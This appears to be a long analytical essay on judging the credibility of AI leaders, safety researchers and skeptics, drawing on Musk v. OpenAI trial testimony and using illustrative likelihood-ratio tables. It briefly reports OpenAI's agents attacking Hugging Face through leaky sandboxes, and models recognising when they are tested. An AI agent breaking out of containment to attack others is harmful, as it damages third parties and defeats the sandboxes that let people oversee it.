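Farrow and Marantz found no single piece of evidence that settled whether Altman could be trusted. Farrow says most of their sources felt they couldn't rely on what Altman told them, even about trivial things. Altman once apparently claimed in an office to be a champion table tennis player and turned out to be one of the worst players there, though he says he was probably joking. People also alleged that he had concealed financial interests and had deceived directors and executives about the safety tests a product needed. Farrow's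 explanation is that Altman works out what the other person wants and says he wants it too. Altman told the reporters that he had a habit of pleasing people and had changed over time.

Remnick had interviewed Altman in 2023 and compared it to "interviewing a cloud". Although he is an experienced interviewer, he didn't learn much about Altman's motives from an hour or so of conversation. Farrow and Marantz learned more by comparing what Altman had told different people over the years, which they couldn't have done from a single interview.

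### The case for Altman

Altman denied under oath that he had misled people in business. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him about former colleagues' statements, Altman repeatedly said he hadn't seen their testimony, Engadget reports. He acknowledged that people had called him deceptive. OpenAI's lead lawyer told reporters that Musk's team had turned to "character assassination" because it had no evidence for its claims.

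Two witnesses who had worked with Altman supported him. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that Altman had been honest with him in all their direct dealings. Bret Taylor, the chairman, testified that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest and had sent a note listing them before the board updated its conflict-of-interest policy. Taylor's evidence matters because documents at the trial showed that Altman had billions of dollars invested in companies that worked with OpenAI. Altman said he generally stayed out of decisions where he might have a conflict.

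Taylor's note is a specific, checkable fact. But Taylor joined the board after Altman's return, so he has no firsthand knowledge of what Altman told the previous directors. An executive who has just lost his job for lack of candour also has a strong reason to be careful with the next board.

Achiam worked for OpenAI when he testified, so he had a stake too. But he is not an obvious flatterer. As an intern there, he challenged Musk about AI safety at a company meeting, and Musk called him a "jackass".

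Achiam's testimony also contradicts the accusation less directly than it seems to. The critics say Altman tells each person what they want to hear. Someone who dealt with him only one-on-one might never notice, because the contradictions would appear only when two people compared notes. But an accusation is too easy to maintain if no amount of testimony from satisfied colleagues can count against it. Listeners should give Achiam's evidence some weight and ask the critics for pairs of statements by Altman that can't both be true.

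The staff letter has similar limits. About 700 people signed it to ask for Altman's return, and OpenAI's lawyers reminded the jury that this was the vast majority of the company. But the signers may have wanted him back for the sake of their jobs or shares, and few of them can have known what he had told the board. Sutskever signed it within days of voting to dismiss Altman. He recalls Toner telling executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with its mission, and he strongly disagreed. He therefore probably signed to save the company, and his signature doesn't show that he had changed his mind about Altman's honesty.

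After Altman's return, the new board set up a committee that included Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, and it hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the firm had found that trust had broken down between Altman and the previous board, and that his conduct had not made it necessary to remove him. OpenAI did not publish the full findings. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers but was too far removed to judge the investigation.

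### What the jury decided

The jury that found for OpenAI did not decide whether its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, and nobody asked the jurors whether Altman was generally honest. The first question on the verdict form was whether Musk had sued too late, and the jurors were to stop there if he had. After deliberating for about two hours, they unanimously agreed that he had. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that they answered only the questions about the time limit. The verdict may have looked like a judgment of Altman's honesty because Molo had told the jurors that OpenAI couldn't win if they didn't believe him.

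The nine jurors' verdict was only advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it the same day. Musk wrote afterwards that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, but the court had not found that they stole one.

Later rulings haven't addressed Altman's honesty either. Musk said he would appeal, and on 19 May he asked the judge for an early final judgment on the finished part of the case so that he could. By mid-August she had not granted one and he had not appealed, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language legal summary. The rest of the case is mostly about whether OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition, and about OpenAI's claims against Musk. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reports that in July the judge appointed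 a retired federal judge to help the two sides settle.

### The transfer problem

Murati's firsthand knowledge of Altman does not pass to the people who hear her testify. She knows what he told her, but they know only what she says he told her. They have to decide whether she is honest and whether she understood what happened, and they can only do so with the social sense they would otherwise have used on Altman. This is the transfer problem. Local discrimination belongs to the colleague, and when the colleague reports it, the public is back to ubiquitous discrimination with a new person to judge. (Domain-specific discrimination, which specialists use on one another, is equally hard to pass on.)

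OpenAI's directors had the same problem. Sutskever testified that he believed Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time, and that he saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met. He hadn't often talked to either of them in 2023 before he raised his concerns. The directors could judge for themselves what Altman told the board, but they had to rely on executives' accounts of how he treated them.

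Rivalry is the most obvious reason to doubt the witnesses. Musk runs xAI, Murati runs Thinking Machines Lab, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, so all three could benefit if investors or researchers lost confidence in OpenAI. But Murati and Sutskever were already complaining about Altman when they worked for him. Sutskever wrote his memo in 2023, before he left OpenAI and founded his company in 2024, so that company can't be the reason for the memo. Rivalry within OpenAI might explain their complaints, since Murati briefly got Altman's job and Sutskever believed that Altman was setting him against another researcher, Jakub Pachocki.

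Sutskever's criticism of OpenAI's chief executive deserves more weight than the same criticism from Musk, because it could cost Sutskever money. When he gave his deposition, he still had a stake in OpenAI, which had gained value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He and Murati were also under oath. The threat of prosecution probably makes witnesses less likely to invent incidents, but it does little to make a general opinion such as "not always" more reliable.

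Sutskever also admitted things that made him look careless. He had named people in the memo as possible witnesses to particular incidents without speaking to them, and when OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He also thought the board had been inexperienced and had rushed the process. These admissions weaken his memo but make him a more credible witness, because someone who wanted only to damage Altman would have had little reason to volunteer them.

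### Counting the witnesses

Several people say that Altman misled colleagues, but if they got that view from one another, they are like Goldman's guru and his followers and count as one. Witnesses are independent if the truth of the accusation is the only thing that would make their statements agree. A listener can then multiply their likelihood ratios:

combined ratio = ratio for witness 1 × ratio for witness 2 × …

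Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that some executive habitually misleads his staff. Each colleague with firsthand knowledge has a 60% chance of accusing him if he does and a 20% chance if he doesn't, a ratio of 3. Suppose also that people who pass on what a colleague told them repeat it faithfully four times in five, and the rest of the time report an accusation whatever they heard. With these invented figures, the listener's estimate changes as follows:

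| What the listener hears | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| One firsthand witness | 3 | 56% |
| Two independent firsthand witnesses | 9 | 79% |
| Three independent firsthand witnesses | 27 | 92% |
| One firsthand witness and two people known to be repeating that witness | 3 | 56% |
| Only a secondhand report | 1.9 | 45% |
| Only a thirdhand report | 1.5 | 40% |

Much of Sutskever's memo belongs in the lower half of the table. He testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He wrote in the memo that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but he never asked Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has publicly denied that it fired Altman. Sutskever also included a damaging claim about Brockman's departure from an earlier employer,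 again on Murati's word and without asking Brockman.

The incident over the safety review seems to have reached the directors in the same way. In one section of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about the opinion of Jason Kwon, an OpenAI lawyer, on the safety board. All of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review. His memo therefore does not appear to be independent evidence for Murati's testimony about the incident.

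Sutskever told Eddy that he had "fully believed" what Murati told him. He had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", although no new facts had changed his view. He still thought secondhand knowledge was useful as "an invitation for further investigation". That seems right, since his memo gave the directors good reason to question the people he named. He couldn't say whether they had questioned any of them.

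Some of the evidence against Altman doesn't depend on Murati. Sutskever says that Altman told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run, and he heard his half directly. Toner and the other directors had their own dealings with Altman. Microsoft helped Altman return in 2023, but by 2026 some of its executives were complaining as well. Marantz and Farrow report the executives' claim that OpenAI reaffirmed Microsoft's exclusive rights on the same day it announced a deal with Amazon that was incompatible with those rights. Microsoft's public statement was milder. All of these people had interests to protect, but their interests differed, so they are less likely to have shared a motive for inventing the same fault.

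A listener should probably count the eight witnesses Molo cited in court as more than one but far fewer than eight. Molo chose them to help his client, Musk, who was one of the eight. Farrow and Marantz's hundred interviews are a fairer sample, but people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. The chief executive of any large company has probably misled somebody at some point, so it matters whether Altman's colleagues complain more than those of other chief executives would. Farrow, an experienced investigative reporter, says he has never worked on a story in which one accusation was so common. That is some evidence that they do, although nobody has interviewed a hundred colleagues of every other lab head for comparison.

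The reporters also found a case in which many people's testimony was weak evidence. More than half a dozen government officials, investors and rivals called Farrow with lurid claims about Altman's private life, and many people in the industry treated one of these claims as common knowledge. After months of work, Farrow and Marantz found no evidence for it and concluded that it appeared to be untrue. Farrow says that Altman's opponents were spreading it, including intermediaries for Musk, some of whom Musk had paid. Musk declined to be interviewed, though his intermediaries responded to some of what the reporters wrote. Someone who heard the rumour from ten well-connected people might reasonably have thought it was well supported, with no way of knowing that all ten had a common source.

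The more reliable witnesses agree more about what Altman did than about why he did it. A manager may tell two people incompatible things because he is lying or because he is indecisive. Sutskever's memo included a complaint about weakness, that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected Dario Amodei's conditions for staying at OpenAI, which reportedly included running all of its research and firing Brockman. Sutskever thought Altman should have rejected them outright. Farrow, who came to know Altman fairly well, does not see him as especially Machiavellian, and thinks he moves easily between versions of reality as he tries to win people over. There is quite strong evidence that colleagues couldn't rely on what Altman told them, but weaker evidence that he set out to deceive them.

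### Why colleagues keep quiet

Former employees who say nothing about a lab head may still have criticisms of him. In May 2024, news reports revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision on shares and was embarrassed by it. He also said OpenAI had never used it to take back anybody's shares. OpenAI then said it would not enforce the agreements.

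While such terms were in force, a former employee's silence was almost no evidence that they lacked complaints, because anyone with complaints had a great deal to lose by voicing them. An outsider who noticed how few former employees criticised OpenAI in public before May 2024 could easily have taken this as a good sign.

Owning shares can keep people quiet even without an agreement, because public criticism may lower the shares' value. Molo tried to find out how much Sutskever's stake was worth, to judge how far it might affect his testimony, but Sutskever's lawyer told him not to give a figure. Loyalty can also keep people quiet. Brockman gave up his job for Altman within hours, and a friend like that is unlikely to go to a journalist about him. Some people may also not want to be in the news.

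The trial overcame some of these obstacles, because a witness under oath can't easily refuse to say whether his former boss was honest. But it happened only because Musk, Altman's rival, had the money and the motive to sue. Much of what the public knows about Altman from his colleagues therefore comes from a lawsuit in which his rival's lawyers asked many of the questions. OpenAI's lawyers could question the same witnesses, and much of what Sutskever admitted about his memo came out when Eddy questioned him for OpenAI.

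### What the testimony bears on

Colleagues' testimony helps people judge a lab head's promises about how his company behaves. When Altman asks people to trust OpenAI to do the right thing, they need to know whether its internal checks work and whether he reports them accurately. Murati's example bears on both. If Altman gave OpenAI's chief technology officer a wrong answer about a safety review, whether he lied or was only careless, a senator or a customer should want confirmation from someone other than Altman.

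Colleagues can also reveal plans that outsiders couldn't have guessed from Altman's interviews. According to Farrow, OpenAI's leaders once considered offering their most advanced future technology to competing countries, including China and Russia, and some employees threatened to resign over it. OpenAI says this was one of many ideas and never went ahead. Knowing about such plans matters to anyone deciding how much control governments should have over these companies.

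Sutskever and Murati know a great deal about the technology, but the lawyers asked them about Altman's conduct, so their testimony doesn't show how dangerous AI is. A company might build harmless products or something that nobody can control, whether its chief executive is scrupulous or misleads his colleagues.

The testimony weakens one piece of evidence for Altman's sincerity, his February 2015 post about the dangers of superhuman AI, written before OpenAI existed. Marantz says that many of the researchers most capable of building advanced AI were frightened of it, and that, according to many people, Altman recruited them by saying he was as scared as they were. Three months after the post, he emailed Musk to propose a Manhattan Project for AI. If Altman does tell people what they want to hear, his early warnings may have been meant partly for the people he hoped to work with. They are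 still evidence that he believed in the danger, but weaker evidence than Amodei's contribution to the 2013 debate is for Amodei.

### Musk, Amodei and Hassabis

The trial also produced testimony about Musk. Mint reports Brockman's account of a 2017 negotiation over turning OpenAI into a for-profit company that Musk would control. Musk sent the co-founders Teslas beforehand, and Brockman felt that he was "buttering us up". When they refused to give him a controlling share, Musk left the meeting with a painting of a Tesla that had been brought as a gift. Text messages show Altman discussing how to manage Musk's moods with Shivon Zilis, a close associate of Musk and former OpenAI board member.

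Musk was suing Brockman and Altman, so they had good reason to make him look bad. But the text messages dated from the time of the events, as did a trophy of a golden donkey's backside that colleagues gave Achiam after Musk called him a jackass. Together they show that Musk had a temper and wanted control. They give little evidence about whether he told the truth, while Altman's colleagues were mostly asked about Altman's honesty.

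Amodei helped to award that trophy when he led a safety team at OpenAI. Former colleagues have said much less about him under oath. Sutskever testified to an overall sense that Amodei's conditions for OpenAI had been unfair, but admitted he did not know precisely what they were. He also remembered a call with Amodei and other Anthropic leaders, the weekend after Altman's dismissal, about merging the two companies and putting Anthropic in charge. He didn't know which side had suggested it, and the talks soon ended. The merger would have given Amodei control of his former employer, but it was not dishonest to consider it.

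Farrow relates an account in which Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela of working against him while they were still at OpenAI. Altman named another executive as his source, but when the Amodeis called that executive in, he denied having said it. Altman then denied having made the accusation. The story is more damaging to Altman than to the Amodeis, but they left to start a competing company, so a listener would want to hear from the other executive before relying on it.

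There is no comparable testimony about Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and led it after Google bought it. No board has publicly dismissed him for lack of candour, and no former colleague has testified about his honesty at a trial. His colleagues may have no complaints, or they may never have had a reason to complain in public. A listener can't tell which, so the lack of accusations is only weak evidence that Hassabis is more honest than Altman. Stronger evidence would require asking the colleagues of all four men the same questions, and so far only Musk's lawsuit has come close, for two of them.

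## How well can outsiders judge safety researchers who warn of catastrophe?

No colleague of a well-known safety researcher seems to have been questioned under oath about his honesty, so outsiders have less testimony about these researchers than about Altman. But they often know what a researcher gave up to speak. Geoffrey Hinton left Google, Daniel Kokotajlo refused an agreement that would have protected his OpenAI shares, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before he would have owned any shares in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky had no such job to leave, but he has spent most of his adult life arguing that superhuman AI could kill everyone.

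### What each of them gave up

Hinton, whose research on neural networks made today's AI possible, announced in May 2023 that he had left Google. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, and that "Google has acted very responsibly". His praise for Google makes a grudge an unlikely motive. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI* quotes him as saying he couldn't speak freely as long as Google paid him.

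Geoffrey Hinton didn't give up much money when he left Google. He was 75 and told the BBC that it was time to retire, according to ČT24's *Kmotr umělé inteligence končí v Google, „aby mohl mluvit o hrozbách“*. WHDH's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers* reports that he had worked there only part-time, and Startup Daily reports that Google had paid US$44 million for the company he formed with two students. But he also told The New York Times that he partly regretted his life's work, which eminent scientists rarely say.

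Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that when Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign the company's non-disparagement clause, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI soon said it would not enforce such terms, so he may have lost nothing. But he couldn't count on that when he refused, and listeners should judge his motives by what he expected to lose. His refusal shows most directly that he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI, which someone who merely disliked the company might also want. He then used that freedom to start a nonprofit that warns about AI.

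Coxon is a 27-year-old British mathematician who worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September 2026 with a series of posts on X that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for four months, and that employees there must stay for six before their shares vest, or become theirs. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. Mills contrasts him with researchers who resigned from Google over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested.

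Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI. When the political scientist Robert Reich asked him why at a Stanford event in November, he replied, "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money." NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that when Reich accused him of dodging a question, he agreed that he was. People on social media ridiculed him. A few days later, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, which he did not name.

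A promise made after public ridicule is weaker evidence than an unprompted one, because even someone who cared only about his image would make it. His answer on stage is more informative. It made him look bad when he could easily have given a better one, which suggests he doesn't manage his image very carefully. It also shows that in November he still preferred keeping the money to gaining credibility by giving it up.

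Yudkowsky did not attend high school or university. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. The original aim was to build superhuman AI, but he later decided that it would be dangerous and turned to finding out how to make it safe. In 2025 he and a colleague, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He took part in the 62-page strategy debate with Amodei in 2013, so he was making his case long before any AI lab was selling a chatbot.

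His sacrifice is harder to assess than the other three. He has a stake in the warning, because his institute depends on donations and the warning has brought him readers and followers. But few people paid attention to the subject when he began. Alexander describes Elon Musk's appearance at an early AI safety conference as a billionaire agreeing to spend time with "powerless nerds". In 2005, a person who wanted money or status had many better options than worrying about AI that didn't yet exist.

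### How much a sacrifice proves

Making a sacrifice to give a warning is evidence of sincerity, because people who don't believe the warning are unlikely to make one. If believers are 20 times as likely as non-believers to refuse $2 million, a refusal is evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 20, that the person believes the warning.

To get from there to the truth of the warning, a listener also has to know how well experts' beliefs track the truth. Call the ratio for sincerity *r*. Let *s* be the proportion of such experts who would believe the warning if it were true, and *f* the proportion who would believe it if it were false. The likelihood ratio of the act for the truth of the warning is then:

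(s × r + 1 − s) / (f × r + 1 − f)

As *r* grows, this approaches *s*/*f* but never exceeds it. In the unreliable field from the earlier table, where 60% of experts believe a true claim and 40% believe a false one, the limit is 1.5. Even a researcher who gave up a billion dollars couldn't persuade a listener beyond that limit. If experts believed 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones, the limit would be 19.

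The next table applies the formula to the four people, using the unreliable field. The sincerity ratios are illustrative guesses. Hinton's is the lowest because he was ready to retire, and Kokotajlo's is the highest because he risked a large sum that he could have kept by signing. Coxon's reflects both the shares he gave up and the ones he kept. Yudkowsky's reflects his early start, offset by the living he has since made from the subject.

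| Speaker | Ratio for sincerity (illustrative) | Resulting ratio for truth | A 10% estimate of the danger becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 5 | 1.31 | 13% |
| Kokotajlo | 20 | 1.44 | 14% |
| Coxon | 8 | 1.37 | 13% |
| Yudkowsky | 10 | 1.39 | 13% |

The guesses about sincerity have little effect on the ratios for truth. Doubling Kokotajlo's ratio for sincerity raises his ratio for truth only to 1.47, and halving Hinton's lowers his to 1.19. The reliability of experts on AI risk matters much more, and no sacrifice can establish it. Fleischmann sacrificed his reputation for cold fusion, and Joseph Weber sacrificed his for gravitational-wave detections that his colleagues had stopped believing.

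If the four had reached their views independently, multiplying their ratios for truth would raise a listener's probability from 10% to about 29%, but they didn't. Yudkowsky's writing shaped much of the community that Kokotajlo comes from, and Coxon worked among people who had been discussing the same arguments for years. Hinton's view is the most independent, because he had a long career in neural networks before he took up the subject.

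### Researchers who make no news

Coxon was among the first employees to leave Anthropic over the risks of AI, according to the Polish radio station RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Several others had left OpenAI and other companies for the same reason. Newspapers report such resignations, but they don't run stories about researchers who aren't worried and stay in their jobs.

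Suppose a lab has 3,000 employees, and each has a 0.3% chance of resigning in public alarm during the year if the danger is serious and a 0.1% chance if it isn't. With these invented figures, the chance that at least one person resigns is almost 100% in the first case and 95% in the second, so the news that somebody resigned has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05. The number of resignations would be much stronger evidence, because the lab should expect nine in the first case and three in the second. A listener therefore needs to know how many people left and how many work there, but news stories about a single resignation rarely give both.

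Some researchers who stay are worried too. In March 2023 hundreds of academics and businesspeople signed a call to pause the development of new AI models for at least six months. Hinton, who was still at Google, didn't sign, according to ČT24. An outsider who concluded from this that he wasn't worried would have been proved wrong within two months.

Some people who are as worried as Coxon choose to stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), answered Coxon's posts by saying that staff do believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026) quotes Amodei: "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

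Safety researchers who leave AI labs and those who stay may disagree less about the danger than about how to respond to it. Coxon wrote that if a race is inevitable, one shouldn't take part in it. Amodei told CNN that if Anthropic moved too slowly, the wrong people would end up controlling the technology. Both remarks appear in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026). At Stanford, Coxon said he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more impact doing safety research inside a lab, and he didn't rule out going back. His resignation is therefore good evidence that he thought Anthropic was acting wrongly, but it doesn't show that he thinks disaster is more likely than Hubinger does.

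### Donors, books and standing

Safety researchers judge their opponents' claims by asking what those opponents have at stake. In NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*, Hinton says that Jensen Huang has a large financial interest in not slowing AI down. That is a fair point, but researchers who warn of catastrophe have stakes too.

Many safety researchers who warn of catastrophe work for nonprofits that depend on a few donors. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, one of two groups OpenAI called in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe fund groups that study how one might happen, and a group that concluded there was little to fear might struggle to get its next grant. Like the lab head in the earlier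 table, these researchers gain from alarm, though to a lesser degree.

The donors' money also increasingly depends on the labs. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public, though most of it may go to other causes. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that charities from global health to animal welfare are hoping for some of the money, and that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. At the offer price, the shares the founders have pledged are alone worth $112 billion.

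Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of the labs is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". The evidence doesn't fully support this, because most of the money it concerns hasn't arrived. But a safety group that hopes for some of that money has conflicting interests, since it gains both when the public fears AI in general and when Anthropic's share price rises. A listener might expect the group to speak more forcefully about the danger of AI than about a likely donor's faults, although nothing suggests that Redwood has softened a finding. If such a group did criticize a likely donor, the criticism would deserve extra weight.

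Yudkowsky gains from book sales, but he wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI everywhere, which would wipe out much of the value of the shares that donors of this kind hold in AI labs. He has more at stake in his reputation. The public knows him for a single claim, which he put in the title of a book, so changing his mind would badly damage his standing. Someone in that position may overlook evidence against his view without being dishonest.

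Hinton's standing depends less on the warning, since he would still have a Nobel Prize if he were wrong. He says in a recent documentary that he has a duty to use his reputation for this cause, according to the Romanian outlet Știrile ProTV (*„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*). He also joined 400 scientists calling for a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

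### What people who know them say

Coxon's most quoted claim was that AI developers sincerely fear their technology could kill everyone by 2030. It is easier to check than most warnings because it concerns what his colleagues believe, which he could learn by talking to them. Hubinger confirmed it, though his own estimate covered a decade rather than the years to 2030, and Fortune reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. Listeners can rarely get this kind of corroboration about a lab head. Their agreement doesn't show how common the belief is, because employees who disagreed had little reason to reply.

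Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, though he feared it would do so later. He also told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. Someone who wanted to do Anthropic as much damage as possible would have left out both statements.

NDTV's article on Hinton calls Coxon a safety researcher, but he worked on making models more capable, so he has more firsthand knowledge of how fast they improve than of whether people could control them. In November he drew attention to a slide from Anthropic's presentation to investors and called it an important factor in his resignation. The slide plots the computing power saved by improved training methods since July 2024, according to the Argentine news site Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026). Coxon thinks the line shows that progress is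 accelerating.

Researchers disagreed about the slide. Its vertical axis has no numbers, and a footnote says the points are based on internal approximations and are only illustrative. Omar Khattab of MIT said this made the chart literally empty of content, while Thariq, who worked at Anthropic until October, replied that such footnotes are standard legal wording. The chart could show acceleration even without numbers, because on a logarithmic axis growth at a constant rate gives a straight line and faster growth bends it upward, whatever the units. The footnote is a bigger problem, because the bend means nothing if the points are only rough. Coxon conceded that the chart doesn't strictly imply a runaway acceleration driven by software alone. The line also continues to October 2026, a month after he left, so he can't have seen the slide in that form before he resigned, though he may have seen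 an earlier version or the figures behind it.

Not everyone who has worked with Hinton agrees with him. LeCun was a young researcher in Hinton's group in Toronto in the 1980s, yet he isn't worried about a catastrophe. Knowing Hinton personally for years evidently didn't settle the technical question for LeCun.

Hinton's Nobel Prize and decades of research are good evidence that he understands neural networks, but weaker evidence about what goals future systems will have. In Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, he says that today's chatbots are already conscious, which makes him an outlier in his field. He points out that researchers describe a chatbot as "aware" that they are testing it, and says that in ordinary speech this means conscious. Critics answer that a model could recognise a test without experiencing anything. A listener who accepts Hinton's warning because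 of his Nobel Prize should, by the same reasoning, accept that chatbots are conscious, which few will do.

Hinton is also an outsider to some of the people he criticises. In November he told The Guardian he believed that Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, understand the risks but don't care about them. He has worked for none of the three, though some of his view of Altman may come from Sutskever, his former student.

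### Better judges or kinder ones?

Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo belong to a small community that has argued about AI risk for years, largely on internet forums such as LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded. Members of this community have read thousands of each other's posts, worked together, and seen who admits mistakes, so they are far better placed than television viewers to judge whether Yudkowsky is sincere or Kokotajlo careful. Their judgement should therefore be worth more on Collins and Weinel's ranking by closeness.

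But that ranking doesn't account for affection. The farmers near Sellafield had no special reason to like the plant's operators. Members of the safety community are often friends, sometimes share donors, and may want the same cause to succeed. In Bond and DePaulo's review, judges were more likely to believe speakers they had seen before. Alexander, who praises Kokotajlo's refusal to sign, is also his co-author on *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of how AI might develop. Alexander's account of the refusal is still credible, since OpenAI acknowledged that it had asked departing employees to sign. Readers would need more evidence before accepting his opinion of Kokotajlo's judgement.

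People in the AI safety community do criticise one another. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a safety nonprofit, published a long list of his disagreements with Yudkowsky in 2022, along with their points of agreement. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls Anthropic frustrating and its safety culture relatively strong but inadequate. He also objects to a bill Anthropic drafted that would have overridden much state law on AI. Nathan Calvin, another critic, listed nine things that he thought fit poorly with the company's stated mission, such as abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down. Amodei replied at length with a list of costly decisions, including the delay of the model Mythos.

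Safety researchers don't simply protect their friends, but they argue much more about how to respond to the danger than about whether it exists. Someone who concluded that it didn't exist would probably leave the community, and outsiders would stop hearing their opinion. Outsiders can therefore trust the community's judgment of a member's honesty, or the flaws it finds in his argument, more than its agreement that AI could kill everyone. Hubinger, who confirmed Coxon's account, worked at Yudkowsky's institute before he joined Anthropic, so even that confirmation doesn't come from entirely outside the group.

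### Odd manners and closed groups

Outsiders may also judge these people too harshly. Yudkowsky has no degree, wrote a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction to teach his ideas about reasoning, and uses his own terms, which few people know. In Field's survey, 77% of the AI experts had never heard of his term "coherent extrapolated volition" or knew only the name. Field also cites Vael Gates's interviews with around 100 AI experts, in which machine learning researchers preferred writing about AI risk that was technical, less philosophical, and by other machine learning researchers. An argument could therefore fail to persuade experts partly because of its author and style.

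This objection is right about arguments. If Yudkowsky says that nearly any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off, the inference is as good or bad as it would be if Hinton said it. Hinton makes a similar point in CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, where he compares AI to a tiger cub, whose owner should worry unless he is sure it won't want to kill him when it grows up. A listener who finds this sensible from a Nobel laureate and absurd from a man without a degree is judging the speaker. That is reasonable if the listener can't assess the argument and has to rely on testimony, but most people can follow at least part of this one.

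The objection is weaker when used to defend the group. An unusual vocabulary, a revered founder, belief in an approaching catastrophe and friendships that depend on shared belief are also signs of a sect. Outsiders are often right to be wary of such signs, and they can't be expected to read thousands of forum posts before declining to join. Mockery doesn't show that a group is right, because people mock cranks as well as pioneers.

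An outsider can check whether safety researchers are a closed group without learning their vocabulary. Members of a closed group usually suffer badly for disagreeing, and the group's beliefs rarely spread to people who don't depend on it. Christiano publicly disagreed with Yudkowsky and remained respected. Hinton came to the subject after a career elsewhere, and many of the conference authors in the AI Impacts survey are also worried. Yudkowsky's near certainty of disaster has spread much less. Hinton, for example, has put the risk of AI taking control at 10% to 20%, and he told The Guardian that he isn't a doomer.

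## How well can outsiders judge the prominent skeptics?

The best-known skeptics disagree with one another almost as much as they disagree with Hinton. Yann LeCun sees no danger of extinction and doesn't want AI development to slow down. Gary Marcus also doubts that AI will cause extinction, but he expects it to kill some people and wants the government to regulate it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, don't accept the label "skeptic."

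### What each of them denies

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, denies more than the other prominent skeptics. He isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He blames OpenAI's sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain its agents, for the attack on Hugging Face, and called them "leaky and horribly designed". In Seoul on 12 October, he said that an AI takeover was science fiction, according to the Korean news site iNews24. He argued that today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, and that a superhuman system can't suddenly appear because AI improves gradually in many separate areas.

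Yann LeCun thinks machines could one day match people, but he considers large language models, the technology behind chatbots, the wrong way to get there. His new company, AMI Labs, is developing "world models", which learn from video and other sensor data to predict the effects of their actions. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) quotes him saying these could lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence".

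His Seoul argument doesn't fully support his confidence. Even if today's systems can't control anyone, later ones, including his own, might be able to. He also said that AI merely reproduces existing human knowledge except in mathematics and software development. Those exceptions matter because designing better AI is largely mathematics and software.

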